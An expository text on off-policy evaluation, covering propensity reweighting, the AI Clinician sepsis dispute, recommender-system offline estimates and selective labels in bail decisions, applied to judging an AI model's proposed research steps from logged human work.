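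The evaluator also needs the propensities. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) argues that these are usually easier to get right than predictions of results, because whoever collected the data tends to know how the actions were chosen. That is true of a website whose software picks an advertisement at random and stores the probability. Engineers don't record how likely they were to check the configuration, so an evaluator must estimate it from how often engineers did so in similar crashes. Small errors matter when an action is rare. A decision with a true propensity of 1% gets half its proper weight if the estimate is 2%. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, propose an estimator that is more robust to errors in the propensities than self-normalised weights are, but it still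 requires estimates of them.

Reweighting also requires that no unrecorded reasons influenced both the choice and the result. If engineers checked the configuration mainly when a colleague had mentioned that a change looked risky, the recorded checks would succeed more often than checks in general, and no weighting of the written records could correct for this. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that the logs of actions, probabilities and outcomes must be complete.

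### When the policy takes many steps

A policy that makes one decision per record needs one ratio per record. If it makes a series of decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step. For a policy that always has a single preferred action, a record counts only if the person did what the policy would have done at each step. If each of ten steps matches with probability one half, and independently, the share of usable records is

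(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

About one in a thousand recorded sessions would then be usable. If each step matched 90% of the time, 35% would be usable, so these methods work far better for small changes to current practice than for new ways of working.

Some estimators weight each result only by the steps that came before it, so a mismatch late in the session doesn't affect the weight of an early result. This doesn't help if the only result comes at the end, such as whether the run is stable by evening.

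A next-step test can avoid most of the problem by having the model pick one step and the engineer take all the later ones. The new policy then differs from the recorded one at a single decision, so all the other ratios equal 1. If the model takes the later steps too, the reweighting again requires the full product of ratios.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to value an AI's choices from records of human decisions concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues sorted the condition of intensive-care patients into 750 states and their treatment in each four-hour period into 25 actions. Each action combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They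 used about 17,000 admissions to one teaching hospital to estimate how each action moved patients between states, then calculated the policy with the best expected survival, scoring survival as 100 and death as −100.

They built 500 versions of this policy, kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit, and evaluated it with self-normalised weights on about 79,000 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The AI Clinician's median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. If we ignore time discounting, those values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. An improvement this large is a reason for suspicion, since Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed.

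Earlier that year, Komorowski and two other creators of the AI Clinician had helped show how fragile such estimates are. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used sepsis patients from the same database and the same kind of 25-action grid. They repeatedly trained a policy on 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855. On average, doctors had treated only 25 of those 3,855 patients exactly as the policy recommended throughout. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

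With so few patients left, odd policies can look excellent. One estimator that Gottesman and colleagues tried ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, including the doctors' own. Only untreated patients count towards that policy, and doctors leave patients untreated when they are less ill. The learned policies were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues changed only the random starting point of the program that groups patients into states, the new policy agreed with the original on about 26% of treatment choices.

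As a second kind of evidence, the AI Clinician paper reported that deaths were least common where doctors' doses came closest to the system's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues had found a similar pattern for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment, so the pattern can't be used to distinguish a good policy from a useless one. It arises because sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, which makes almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses appear to do best where doctors agreed with it.

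Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the system in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in the original paper's results, a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that when a very sick patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors but hardly at all against an AI that would have done something different, so the AI was barely graded on the hard cases. They also rebuilt the system using data from 5,366 patients, and described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while their version advised no treatment.

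Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) objected in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that Jeter's group had built a different model, included only patients who received both treatments, and drawn conclusions from a single case. Like Gottesman's group, they attributed the no-drug result to the health of the untreated patients. They said the AI policy could not be benefiting in the same way, because it gave more vasopressors than the doctors did. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. They agreed, however, that off-policy evaluation is very difficult, and said the system was nowhere near ready for use on patients.

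The reply is right about the single case, but it doesn't answer the main objection. If the no-drug policy looks good because its estimate covers unusual patients, the AI policy's estimate has a similar problem. It covers whichever patients had doctors who happened to agree with the policy, and nobody knows how unusual those patients were. A 5% chance of a match is also very small when treatment lasts for many periods. At the 128 hospitals, doctors gave close to the recommended amount of fluid about 36% of the time. If matches were independent from one period to the next, fewer than one patient in a million would match for 14 periods in a row, the average length of treatment in the original data. In reality, some usable records remain because matches cluster in particular patients, but this clustering also makes those patients unlikely to be typical.

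Later work has mostly strengthened the doubts. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag used simulated patients, so they could measure a policy's true performance. They hid the patients' glucose level and diabetes status from the learning program, as an incomplete hospital record might. Off-policy estimates for the learned policy were optimistic, and it did badly when they ran it on the simulator. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that a sepsis policy could change significantly with the input measurements, the length of the time step, the scoring of results, or the random seed.

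Researchers who tried to move the AI Clinician from intensive care to emergency departments had a more basic problem. Fewer than 1% of the patients had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% had received no treatment, according to the survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025). A review of AI for sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, calls the assumption that clinicians had no unrecorded reasons for their decisions "rarely true" and recommends treating such models' results as hypotheses. Zhao goes further, with the general conclusion that a high score on historical data is not evidence that a policy will improve care.

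The approach has nevertheless been applied to language models. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate doctors' treatment of sepsis and used a separate numerical model to choose among its suggestions. The doubly robust estimate of the combined policy's value was 0.214 higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. To make that estimate possible, they had the language model choose from 25 coded combinations of doses instead of answering in words, so that they could calculate its exact probability of choosing each one.

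### Next steps written in free text

The models in a next-step test answer in words, and almost every answer is unique. No engineer has ever typed the exact paragraph in which a model proposes to check the configuration, so the model's answers and the recorded decisions have no overlap if they are compared word for word. Comparing two language models is hardly easier, even though both assign a probability to every possible text, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If one model's probability for each of 100 words is only 1.5 times the other's, the ratio for the whole answer is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

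In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured ratios of this kind for agents (language models that act over many steps) in tasks such as online shopping and simulated household chores. The ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Liu and colleagues then made policies of graded quality by replacing from none to all of an agent's actions with random ones, and tested whether each estimator could rank these policies correctly from another agent's records. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation, inverse propensity scoring averaged −0.61, the doubly robust estimator −0.15 and the direct method −0.07. Self-normalised weights reached 0.48, but Liu and colleagues attribute their successes to numerical rounding.

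Their own method, which learns a simulation of the environment from the records and lets the new agent act inside it, averaged 0.82. This is encouraging, but ranking two competent agents would be much harder. Five of the six tests ranked only five policies each, and those policies differed mainly in how often they acted at random.

A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared estimators on 4,961 chatbot prompts and five policies, using ratings from GPT-5 as the standard. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the records to over 80%, but reweighting still put only 47% of pairs of policies in the right order, slightly worse than chance. Smoothing can't help when the records contain too few of the answers a new policy would typically give. For policies that differed meaningfully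 from the one that produced the records, only 19% to 49% of the recorded answers were of that kind.

Even the probabilities were unreliable. When Landesberg and Narayan evaluated a copy of the model that had produced the records, every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was 26% of the records. For a human engineer, there are no such probabilities to retrieve.

The direct method did much better in their tests, ordering 94% of pairs correctly. The doubly robust estimator did no better than the direct method, although *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) had reported that it virtually always improves on inverse propensity scoring. Both results can be right, because the doubly robust estimator can beat reweighting and still gain nothing from its own reweighted part when overlap is poor.

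In this setting, the direct method amounts to grading. Landesberg and Narayan had each policy write new answers, had a model score them, and used a small set of trusted ratings to calibrate the scores. An evaluator could calibrate a next-step grader the same way. If 55% of the recorded steps that the grader scores at 7 out of 10 led to a fix, a score of 7 becomes a forecast of a 55% chance of a fix. This forecast holds for the model's steps only if those scored at 7 would lead to a fix as often as the engineers' steps with the same score. In Landesberg and Narayan's study, calibration failed for a policy designed to be unhelpful, whose converted scores were off by 0.31 on average. They discovered the error by collecting trusted ratings of that policy's answers. To run the same check on research steps, someone would have to carry out a sample of the model's proposals.

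Another response is to treat steps with the same meaning as the same step. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, represent each pair of prompt and answer as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. They choose weights that make the recorded points resemble the new model's as closely as possible, then use those weights in place of the ratios in the doubly robust formula. A record of "raise the memory cap" would then count as evidence about "give the job more RAM", and the method would not need propensities. In a simulation with very little overlap, the method had a lower average error than the standard estimators.

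But similarly worded texts can differ in important ways. Liu and colleagues warn that two texts that differ only by a negation can lie close together yet lead to entirely different events. "See whether yesterday's change caused this" and "undo yesterday's change" are also close in meaning, but only the second alters the run.

The evaluator can also sort steps into a few types, much as Pei and colleagues did with doses. For crashing runs, the types might include "check the configuration", "raise a limit" and "run a diagnostic test". *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reduces each of the coach's replies to a choice of tool and a choice of style, and estimates the propensities of those choices. It also caps every weight at 50, which limits the influence of any one reply but introduces some bias, and it does not claim to give an unbiased estimate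 of long-run value.

Sorting records by kind of situation and type of step makes overlap possible but leaves few records in each combination. With 1,000 decision points, 20 kinds of situation and 10 types of step, the 200 combinations have an average of five records each. The combinations with the fewest records will be those where people rarely do what the model suggests, and evaluators most want to know about these. Gottesman and colleagues write that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried." The estimate also reflects how engineers carried out the step. If their configuration checks usually worked because they knew which settings to suspect, a model that looks through the wrong file would get credit for their knowledge.

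A hospital records whether the patient lived, but a research session seldom contains a result for any single step. It usually has only an ending, which comes hours later, after dozens of other decisions. The ending can serve as the result, but it is noisy. If a better step raises the chance of a good ending from 50% to 55%, an evaluator needs an effective sample of about 1,560 sessions per option to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

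Anthropic's 129 detours could not be reweighted to value other choices, even if there were thousands of them, because the evaluators picked them for how the researcher's step turned out. Reweighting corrects for how people chose their actions, but not for a sample in which every recorded step went badly. An evaluator would have to start again from all the sessions, including the uneventful ones.

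*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) studies what happens when one model takes over from another partway through a task. It identifies the same two obstacles, long sequences and an unlimited choice of text, and concludes that any estimator can be validated only by running some of the alternatives.

Teams can make their future records more suitable for these methods by making some choices at random. Mobile health researchers already randomize whether to send a phone user a prompt to exercise, and Zhao recommends that they report the probabilities. An engineering team could do something similar whenever an engineer and a model propose different steps and the engineer considers both acceptable. The team would flip a coin to choose the step, then record the situation, both proposals and whether the run was stable by evening.

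The two actions are then "follow the engineer" and "follow the model", so it doesn't matter that every proposal is worded differently. Each has a propensity of exactly one half, and unrecorded reasons can't affect which one is chosen. After 400 tosses, the team would know the success rate of each option to within about 7 percentage points, for the kind of decision its engineers were willing to settle by coin toss.

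## What do recommender systems do about items they never showed?

A website that recommends news, films or products has the same gap in its records as an engineering team. When it shows a visitor one article, it records whether the visitor clicks on it, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on any of the others. To find out whether a new selection policy would attract more clicks, analysts must estimate how often visitors would have clicked on articles that the old policy never showed.

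The website has an advantage, though, because software made the choice. The software can store the probability of each pick, and its owners can have it pick at random for some visitors. They can also run the new policy on live visitors later to check the estimate. Recommender systems are therefore the best place to learn how far to trust estimates made from records.

### Replaying a random log

The simplest method is replay, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested on Yahoo's front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. The page highlighted one news story at a time. For some visitors, Yahoo chose that story at random and logged whether they clicked. To evaluate a new policy, the evaluator checks which story the policy would have highlighted on each of these visits, and keeps only the visits where the visitor saw that story.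 The estimate is the click rate over the visits kept.

Suppose there are ten articles and 100,000 logged visits. On each visit, the randomly chosen article had a one in ten chance of being the one the new policy prefers, so replay keeps about 10,000 visits. If visitors clicked in 450 of them, the estimated click rate is 4.5%, with a 95% interval of about 4.1% to 4.9%. The kept visits are a fair sample because the random choice did not depend on who was visiting. In the previous section's terms, each kept visit has a propensity of 1/10, so all the weights are equal and replay gives the same answer as self-normalized weighting.

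Replay can also evaluate a policy that learns as it goes. The evaluator adds only the surviving visits to the policy's memory, since a live policy would see results only for the articles it showed. Li and colleagues prove that the policy then builds up the same kind of history as it would in live use, provided that visits are independent and the articles' appeal doesn't change.

News recommendation violates that last condition. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, a 2014 paper, calls the resulting problem time acceleration. With ten articles to choose from, a policy that would learn from 10,000 visits in an hour of live use learns from only 1,000 in an hour of replayed data, while the news goes stale just as fast. This favors crude policies that need little data. The paper suggests that this may be why a method that ignored all information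 about the visitor won a public contest scored by replay.

Li and colleagues tested a fixed policy by replaying about 40 million Yahoo visits from ten days in November 2009. About 20 articles were available at any moment, so the replay would have kept roughly 2 million of those visits. The estimated click rate was very close to the live one on every day. Before comparing the rates, they had to count consecutive views of one story as a single visit, because live visitors kept seeing the same winning story and may have become less likely to click on it.

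In later tests, unlogged business rules, such as forcing a story onto the page for a set time, made live click rates differ from the estimates. The gap varied from day to day but was similar for different policies on the same day, so the estimates were a better guide to which policy would perform best than to how many clicks it would get.

Replaying engineers' records in the same way can mislead, because engineers don't choose at random. The replay would keep only the decision points where the model and the engineer chose the same step. In the earlier example of 200 crashes, replaying a policy of always checking the configuration would give 70% instead of the true 50%.

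Random choices also mean that some visitors see articles nobody would have picked for them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that choosing uniformly at random may be unrealistic where mistakes have serious consequences. Companies therefore limit how much they randomize. At Netflix, a small fraction of viewers get artwork and video previews from a partly random policy with known probabilities. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, consider these logged probabilities the most important ingredient in offline estimates that match live results. *ACT* (2025) describes a system that randomizes even less. On a small fraction of requests, it puts two randomly chosen items in prominent positions and leaves the rest of the list alone, because shuffling everything can make the page much worse for the user.

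### Correcting for what people saw

Without a random log, the evaluator has only the clicks and ratings that people's tastes and the old policy produced. People mostly watch films they expect to like, so low ratings are scarce. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compares showing someone a film to giving a patient a drug. In both cases, the evaluator sees the result only for those who got the treatment.

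They demonstrated the danger with film ratings, using a computer to fill in the missing ones so that they knew every viewer's rating of every film. They then hid about 95% of the ratings, making a four- or five-star rating 64 times as likely to stay visible as a one-star rating. Next, they compared two flawed predictors of people's ratings. One predicted five stars for some one-star films. The other made the much smaller mistake of predicting five stars for the same number of four-star films.

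The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first predictor and 0.026 for the second. On the visible ratings alone, they were 0.011 and 0.173. The worse predictor appeared far better because hardly any of the one-star ratings that would have exposed its mistakes were visible. Schnabel and colleagues corrected this with inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity was the probability that a rating would be visible. This brought the averages back to their true values.

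A next-step grader could look more accurate than it is for the same reason. Suppose an evaluator tests a grader by checking its scores against the results of steps that engineers took. Engineers rarely take steps they think are terrible, so the test would rarely expose a grader that cannot recognize a terrible step. That grader might give high scores to a model that often proposes such steps.

When people choose for themselves what to watch or rate, the evaluator has to estimate the propensities. Even a little random data helps. Yahoo asked 5,400 users of its music service to rate ten randomly chosen songs each. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of those ratings to estimate how likely people were to rate songs they liked or disliked. A predictor trained with weights based on those estimates had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the remaining random ratings, compared with 1.89 for one trained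 without weights. In a mock coat shop, where they estimated propensities only from facts about the shoppers and the coats, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the lack of random data may not be the whole reason for the smaller improvement.

Where an item appears on the page also matters, because people pay more attention to the top. Suppose 5% of viewers click on film A at the top of the page and 3% click on film B in fifth place. If a random film would get 6% at the top and 2% in fifth place, A does worse than average for its position and B does better, even though A has the higher click rate. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction of this kind at Netflix. It compares each item with a random item in the same position, then averages the differences over all the positions where the item appeared.

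Position bias also occurs in human work. When Claude Code lists three possible causes of a crash, the researcher will probably investigate the first one most often, whatever its merits. The record then contains more results for causes that Claude tends to list first. A prominent warning at the top of a log could have the same effect.

### Treating similar actions as one

A shop with thousands of products shows each of them too rarely for ordinary weighting to work. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, propose weighting by the type of action instead. If *e*ᵢ is the type of the action in record *i*, such as a product category, its weight is

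*p*(*e*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, π) / *p*(*e*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, μ),

which is the probability that the new policy π would take some action of that type, divided by the probability that the recorded policy μ would. An action that nobody ever took can now be valued from others of its type.

An evaluator can apply the method to engineering steps. Suppose engineers faced 1,000 similar crashes and started by inspecting something in 400 of them: a graph of memory use in 320 cases and the configuration in 80. The model would always start by inspecting the configuration. If the evaluator weights by the exact action, only the 80 configuration records count, each with a weight of 12.5. If the evaluator treats "inspect something" as one type of action, all 400 records count, each with a weight of 2.5.

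The larger sample is valid only under an assumption that Saito and Joachims call "no direct effect". Once the situation and the type of action are fixed, the exact action must make no further difference to the average result. Suppose instead that looking at the memory graph leads to a fix 20% of the time and looking at the configuration leads to one 60% of the time. The estimate for the model is then

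(320 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.60) / 400 = 28%,

which is less than half the true figure. The 95% interval, from about 24% to 32%, gives no sign that anything is wrong. Weighting by the exact action would give about 60%, with an interval of roughly 49% to 71%.

Grouping can still reduce error when the actions within a type are nearly equivalent. If the two success rates were 55% and 60%, the grouped estimate would be about 56%. Its typical error, counting both bias and chance, would be 4.7 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the estimate from exact actions. Narrower types reduce the bias but leave fewer records in each type.

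In simulations with 10,000 records, Saito and Joachims found that grouping reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 1.4 with 10 possible actions and by a factor of 12 with 5,000. But the descriptions of the actions fully determined the average results in those simulations, so the assumption was true by design. When they broke the assumption by hiding some of the 20 features that described each action, the estimates at first became more accurate, and they were most accurate with four features hidden. Coarser descriptions made the estimates vary less, which outweighed the bias they introduced.

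The evidence from real clicks is weaker. On data from an online fashion shop with 240 items, the method beat inverse propensity scoring in about 80% of resampled datasets when a procedure chose the features automatically, but was no better otherwise. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, call the method's assumption unrealistic and offer a version with a weaker assumption. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that good descriptions are hard to write by hand, and takes them from a model trained to predict results. A research team would struggle to train such a model because it has few recorded results.

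Grouping next steps by type would work better for some types than for others. It would work reasonably well for "undo the last change", which can be done in a limited number of ways, but poorly for "inspect the logs", where most of the skill lies in knowing which log to open and what to look for. If a model has better judgment than the engineers, much of the difference will probably be within types like "inspect the logs", where a grouped estimate cannot detect it.

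### Do the estimates predict live results?

Websites usually determine whether a new policy is better by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to the old policy or the new one. Several companies have recently compared their offline estimates with the results of such tests.

Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, used five candidate policies for ranking advertisements at Meta. Each had served a share of live traffic, so its true click rate was known. Meta's software had not logged the probability of showing each advertisement, because auctions, filters and business rules also affect which one appears after the ranking. They therefore estimated the weights with a classifier that predicts which policy an advertisement came from. They tried the methods from the previous section on 50 random samples of the data. They also tried versions in which the click-prediction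 model learned mainly from advertisements the candidates would be likely to show.

| Method | Average error in the click rate | How often it picked the best of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | 4.1% | 24% |
| Direct method | 14.1% | 36% |
| Direct method, trained toward the candidates | 11.6% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 1.9% | 38% |
| Doubly robust, trained toward the candidates | 2.0% | 44% |

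Even the most successful method usually failed to pick the best candidate, which a random guess would pick 20% of the time. The candidates were almost tied, which made the task very hard. In a simulation where candidates differed in steps of about 5%, the last method in the table picked the best one 90% of the time, even when overlap was poor.

The direct method chose better than inverse propensity scoring although its click rates were much less accurate, probably because its errors were similar for all the candidates. Suppose two policies have true click rates of 5.00% and 5.05%. A method that overstates both by 12% gives 5.60% and 5.66%, which is still the right order. If a method instead overstates the first by 2% and understates the second by 2%, it gives 5.10% and 4.95%, and the worse policy looks better. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation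 Methods* (Konishi, 2026) shows that an A/B test can choose the worse algorithm more often than an offline estimate does. The test gives each algorithm different visitors, so the errors in the two results don't move together. This is also a reason to test all models on the same decision points, as Anthropic did.

At Netflix, where the software logs its probabilities, Guo and colleagues estimated how much removing particular rows of titles from the home page would reduce viewing. Across 11 A/B tests that removed rows, the estimates explained 82% of the variation in the measured effects. That is impressive, but 11 tests is a small number. Guo and colleagues also chose their estimator after trying several, and if they used the same tests to choose it, the 82% would overstate the estimator's accuracy.

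Kong and colleagues' results at Netflix are more mixed. For video previews, two new models beat the old one both offline and live, and they ranked in the same order in both tests. However, the live gains were 0.187% and 0.193%, too close for the order to mean much. For artwork, they tested three changes. Two improved the offline estimate by 1% to 2% on some types of screen but had no detectable effect on viewers' behavior in live tests. The third had an offline gain of 5.7% on one type of screen and a live gain of 0.127% overall. The live measure covered all screens and differed from the one the offline estimate predicted, so the sizes of the offline and live gains aren't comparable. Still, a team that trusted the offline gains would have adopted two changes that had no measurable effect.

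Airbnb uses offline estimates only as a first filter. They take an hour or two, while an A/B test takes weeks, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, consider them too inaccurate to decide which candidates to A/B test. They therefore added a quick live test between the two stages, called interleaving. It merges two rankings into one list, with each equally likely to get the higher place, and counts which ranking's listings people book. Interleaving needed about 50 times less traffic than an A/B test and agreed with its direction in 82% of 29 comparisons. Even this test on real customers disagreed with the A/B test almost one time in five, although chance errors in the A/B tests may account for some of that.

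In one of the disagreements, an Airbnb ranking gave up a little appeal to serve another goal. It made no difference to bookings in an A/B test, but it lost badly in the merged list because its listings appeared next to more attractive ones. A grader who sees two proposed steps side by side could likewise prefer the more attractive one even if both would have led to the same result.

The case closest to engineering is a coding assistant. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares changes in offline scores and user behavior over a series of A/B experiments. The offline scores come from testing the model's suggestions, not from reweighting logs. An offline measure of undesirable suggestions corresponded to how often users dismissed suggestions. But the paper presents its results as hypotheses about particular outcomes, not as a validated way to rank models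 offline.

These comparisons support using offline estimates to discard clearly worse candidates, especially where the software has logged its own probabilities, but give little support for using them to choose between close ones. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran a large experiment at the online shop OTTO to find which offline scores tracked live clicks, purchases and units sold, but nobody has done the equivalent for next-step win rates.

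### What a research team could borrow

Records of past human work contain no deliberate randomness, and later analysis can't add it. They also don't list the options. A news site has a list of the 20 articles it could have shown, but nobody knows which steps an engineer considered. If the engineer never thought of checking the configuration, that step's propensity (its probability of being chosen) was zero, even though other engineers in the same position might have thought of it.

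New records could be better, because a coding assistant is a kind of recommender. When it has several reasonable suggestions, it could choose at random which to present first and store the suggestions with their probabilities. This would measure the effect of making a suggestion, which is smaller than the effect of taking the suggested step if engineers often ignore the advice. The effect of the suggestion may be more useful to a team deciding whether to adopt the assistant. Randomizing the order would also show how much engineers favor whatever comes first.

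Engineers would agree to the coin tosses suggested in the previous section only when two steps look about equally good. This limits the randomness much as *ACT*'s random pairs do. The results would apply only to apparent ties, and the steps people most strongly disagree about would remain untested.

Options that really are nearly tied also take a very long time to tell apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 52%, a team needs about 9,800 results for each option. Yahoo's experiments had about 2 million visits a day for each policy, but a research team that tossed 20 coins every working day would need about four years. If the engineers are wrong about the tie, and one option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, about 100 results for each are enough.

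Clicks also arrive within seconds, while a research result may take days and depend on many later steps. Airbnb has a milder form of this problem, since its users typically travel about twice a year and may search for several days before booking. Zhang and colleagues credit a booking to every search in which the booked listing appeared, because each appearance may have influenced the decision. A research team could similarly credit a successful run to every step that led to it, but useless steps would then get as much credit as the one that found the fault.

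The team could instead use a quicker result, such as whether the step ruled out a possible cause within the hour. This would provide more data sooner, but the team would first have to check that steps that do well on this measure also lead to more working runs. Guo and colleagues warn that recommenders judged on immediate clicks can neglect exploration and lose viewers in the long run. Similarly, a model judged on quick results could learn to choose small, safe checks over the slower experiment that would settle the question.

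## What if people decided for reasons the record does not show?

The software that picks articles for a website uses only stored data, so an analyst can look up everything that influenced its choice. But a person can act on something nobody wrote down. Perhaps the engineer with the crashing run first asked the colleague about the configuration change, and the colleague said it was harmless. Raising the memory limit would then have made sense, but the logs don't include that conversation.

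Reweighting the written record cannot correct for an unrecorded reason like this. Economists and statisticians have studied the problem closely in American bail hearings, where judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant waits for trial in jail.

### Results exist only for people the judge released

A judge at a bail hearing is partly predicting whether the defendant will return to court. The court finds out only if the judge releases the defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In machine learning, a label is the correct answer for a case, and here the judges' own decisions determine which cases have one.

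Missing labels would be manageable if judges decided only from the file, because released defendants could stand in for held ones with the same file. But a judge also sees the defendant. Suppose two defendants have identical files, and the judge releases the one whose family came to court and holds the one who came alone. If family support makes people more likely to return, the released defendant is a poor guide to what the held one would have done. An algorithm that learned from released defendants would rate both as equally likely to return because their files match.

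*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results if judges have no unrecorded reasons and every kind of defendant has some chance of release, a condition called overlap. If judges use information outside the file, it can give only ranges. Overlap is often missing too. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the people every judge would hold never appear among the released.

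Records of human decisions make it much easier to show that an algorithm is too strict than to show that a more generous one is right. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that made very small loans. When the algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the repayment records showed whether the refusal was right, but when it would have approved a loan that an officer refused, there was no repayment to check.

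### How much the missing results could matter

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 70, of whom 14 fail to return. An algorithm would have released 80.

| | Judge released | Judge held |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm would release | 65 people, 10 failed to return | 15 people, results unknown |
| Algorithm would hold | 5 people, 4 failed to return | 15 people, results unknown |

If all 15 people in the top right cell would have returned, the algorithm's failure rate is 10 / 80 = 12.5%. If none would have, it is 25 / 80 = 31.25%. The judge's rate is 14 / 70 = 20%, which is inside that range, so we can't tell from these records which of the two did better. The range would be the same for a hundred thousand defendants in the same proportions.

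The failure rate also ignores the mistake of holding someone who would have returned. An evaluator could instead count both that mistake and the mistake of releasing someone who fails to return. The bottom right cell then drops out of the comparison, because the judge and the algorithm made the same decision about those 15 people and so made the same mistakes. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) uses this idea to narrow the range by confining the uncertainty to cases where the two policies disagree.

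Among the 5 people whom only the judge would release, the judge made 4 mistakes and the algorithm 1. Let *k* be the number of people in the top right cell who would have failed to return. The algorithm makes *k* mistakes there and the judge makes 15 − *k*. The algorithm's total minus the judge's is

(1 + *k*) − (4 + 15 − *k*) = 2*k* − 18,

which could be anything from 18 fewer mistakes to 12 more. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes if *k* is 8 or less, but it has a lower failure rate only if *k* is 5 or less. If *k* is 7, the algorithm has the worse failure rate and still makes four fewer mistakes than the judge. So even complete records would leave the evaluator to decide how bad it is to jail someone unnecessarily.

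### Assuming a limit on the hidden reasons

The ends of the range are hard to believe. At the upper end, the judge would have been right about all 15. Sensitivity analysis sets an explicit limit on how much the unrecorded reasons could matter, instead of allowing any outcome, and shows how the answer changes as that limit is relaxed.

Suppose that 20% of released defendants with files like those of the 15 failed to return, which is odds of 1 to 4. Assume that the people the judge held were at least that risky, and that their odds of failing were at most Γ times as high. Their chance of failing is then at most

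0.25Γ / (1 + 0.25Γ).

| Limit on the odds (Γ) | Most failures to expect among the 15 | Algorithm's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hidden reasons don't matter) | 3.0 | 16.3% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 16.3% to 18.8% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 16.3% to 20.5% |
| 5 | 8.3 | 16.3% to 22.9% |
| No limit | 15.0 | 16.3% to 31.3% |

The algorithm's rate stays below the judge's 20% as long as Γ is less than about 2.7. People who know bail hearings can then discuss whether what judges see in court could nearly triple the odds. The evaluator can also compare Γ with the effects of facts in the file. If a history of missed hearings only doubles the odds of missing another, a single hidden fact would have to be considerably more predictive than that to overturn the result, though several weaker ones could do so together.

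Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, set similar limits on how far average results may differ between people with the same file who were and were not selected. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a stronger assumption. They count the missing result as bad where experts consistently reject a kind of case. If several judges would all have held 5 of the 15 defendants, this rule counts those 5 as failures and raises the bottom of the original range from 12.5% to 18.75%. The assumption is reasonable where experts have learned from results, but it rules out that they all share a mistaken belief, which an evaluation of an algorithm might be meant to find.

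### Using a lenient judge to check a strict one

Judges differ in how many people they release, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method they call contraction. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 people to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 14 fail to return. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 fail to return.

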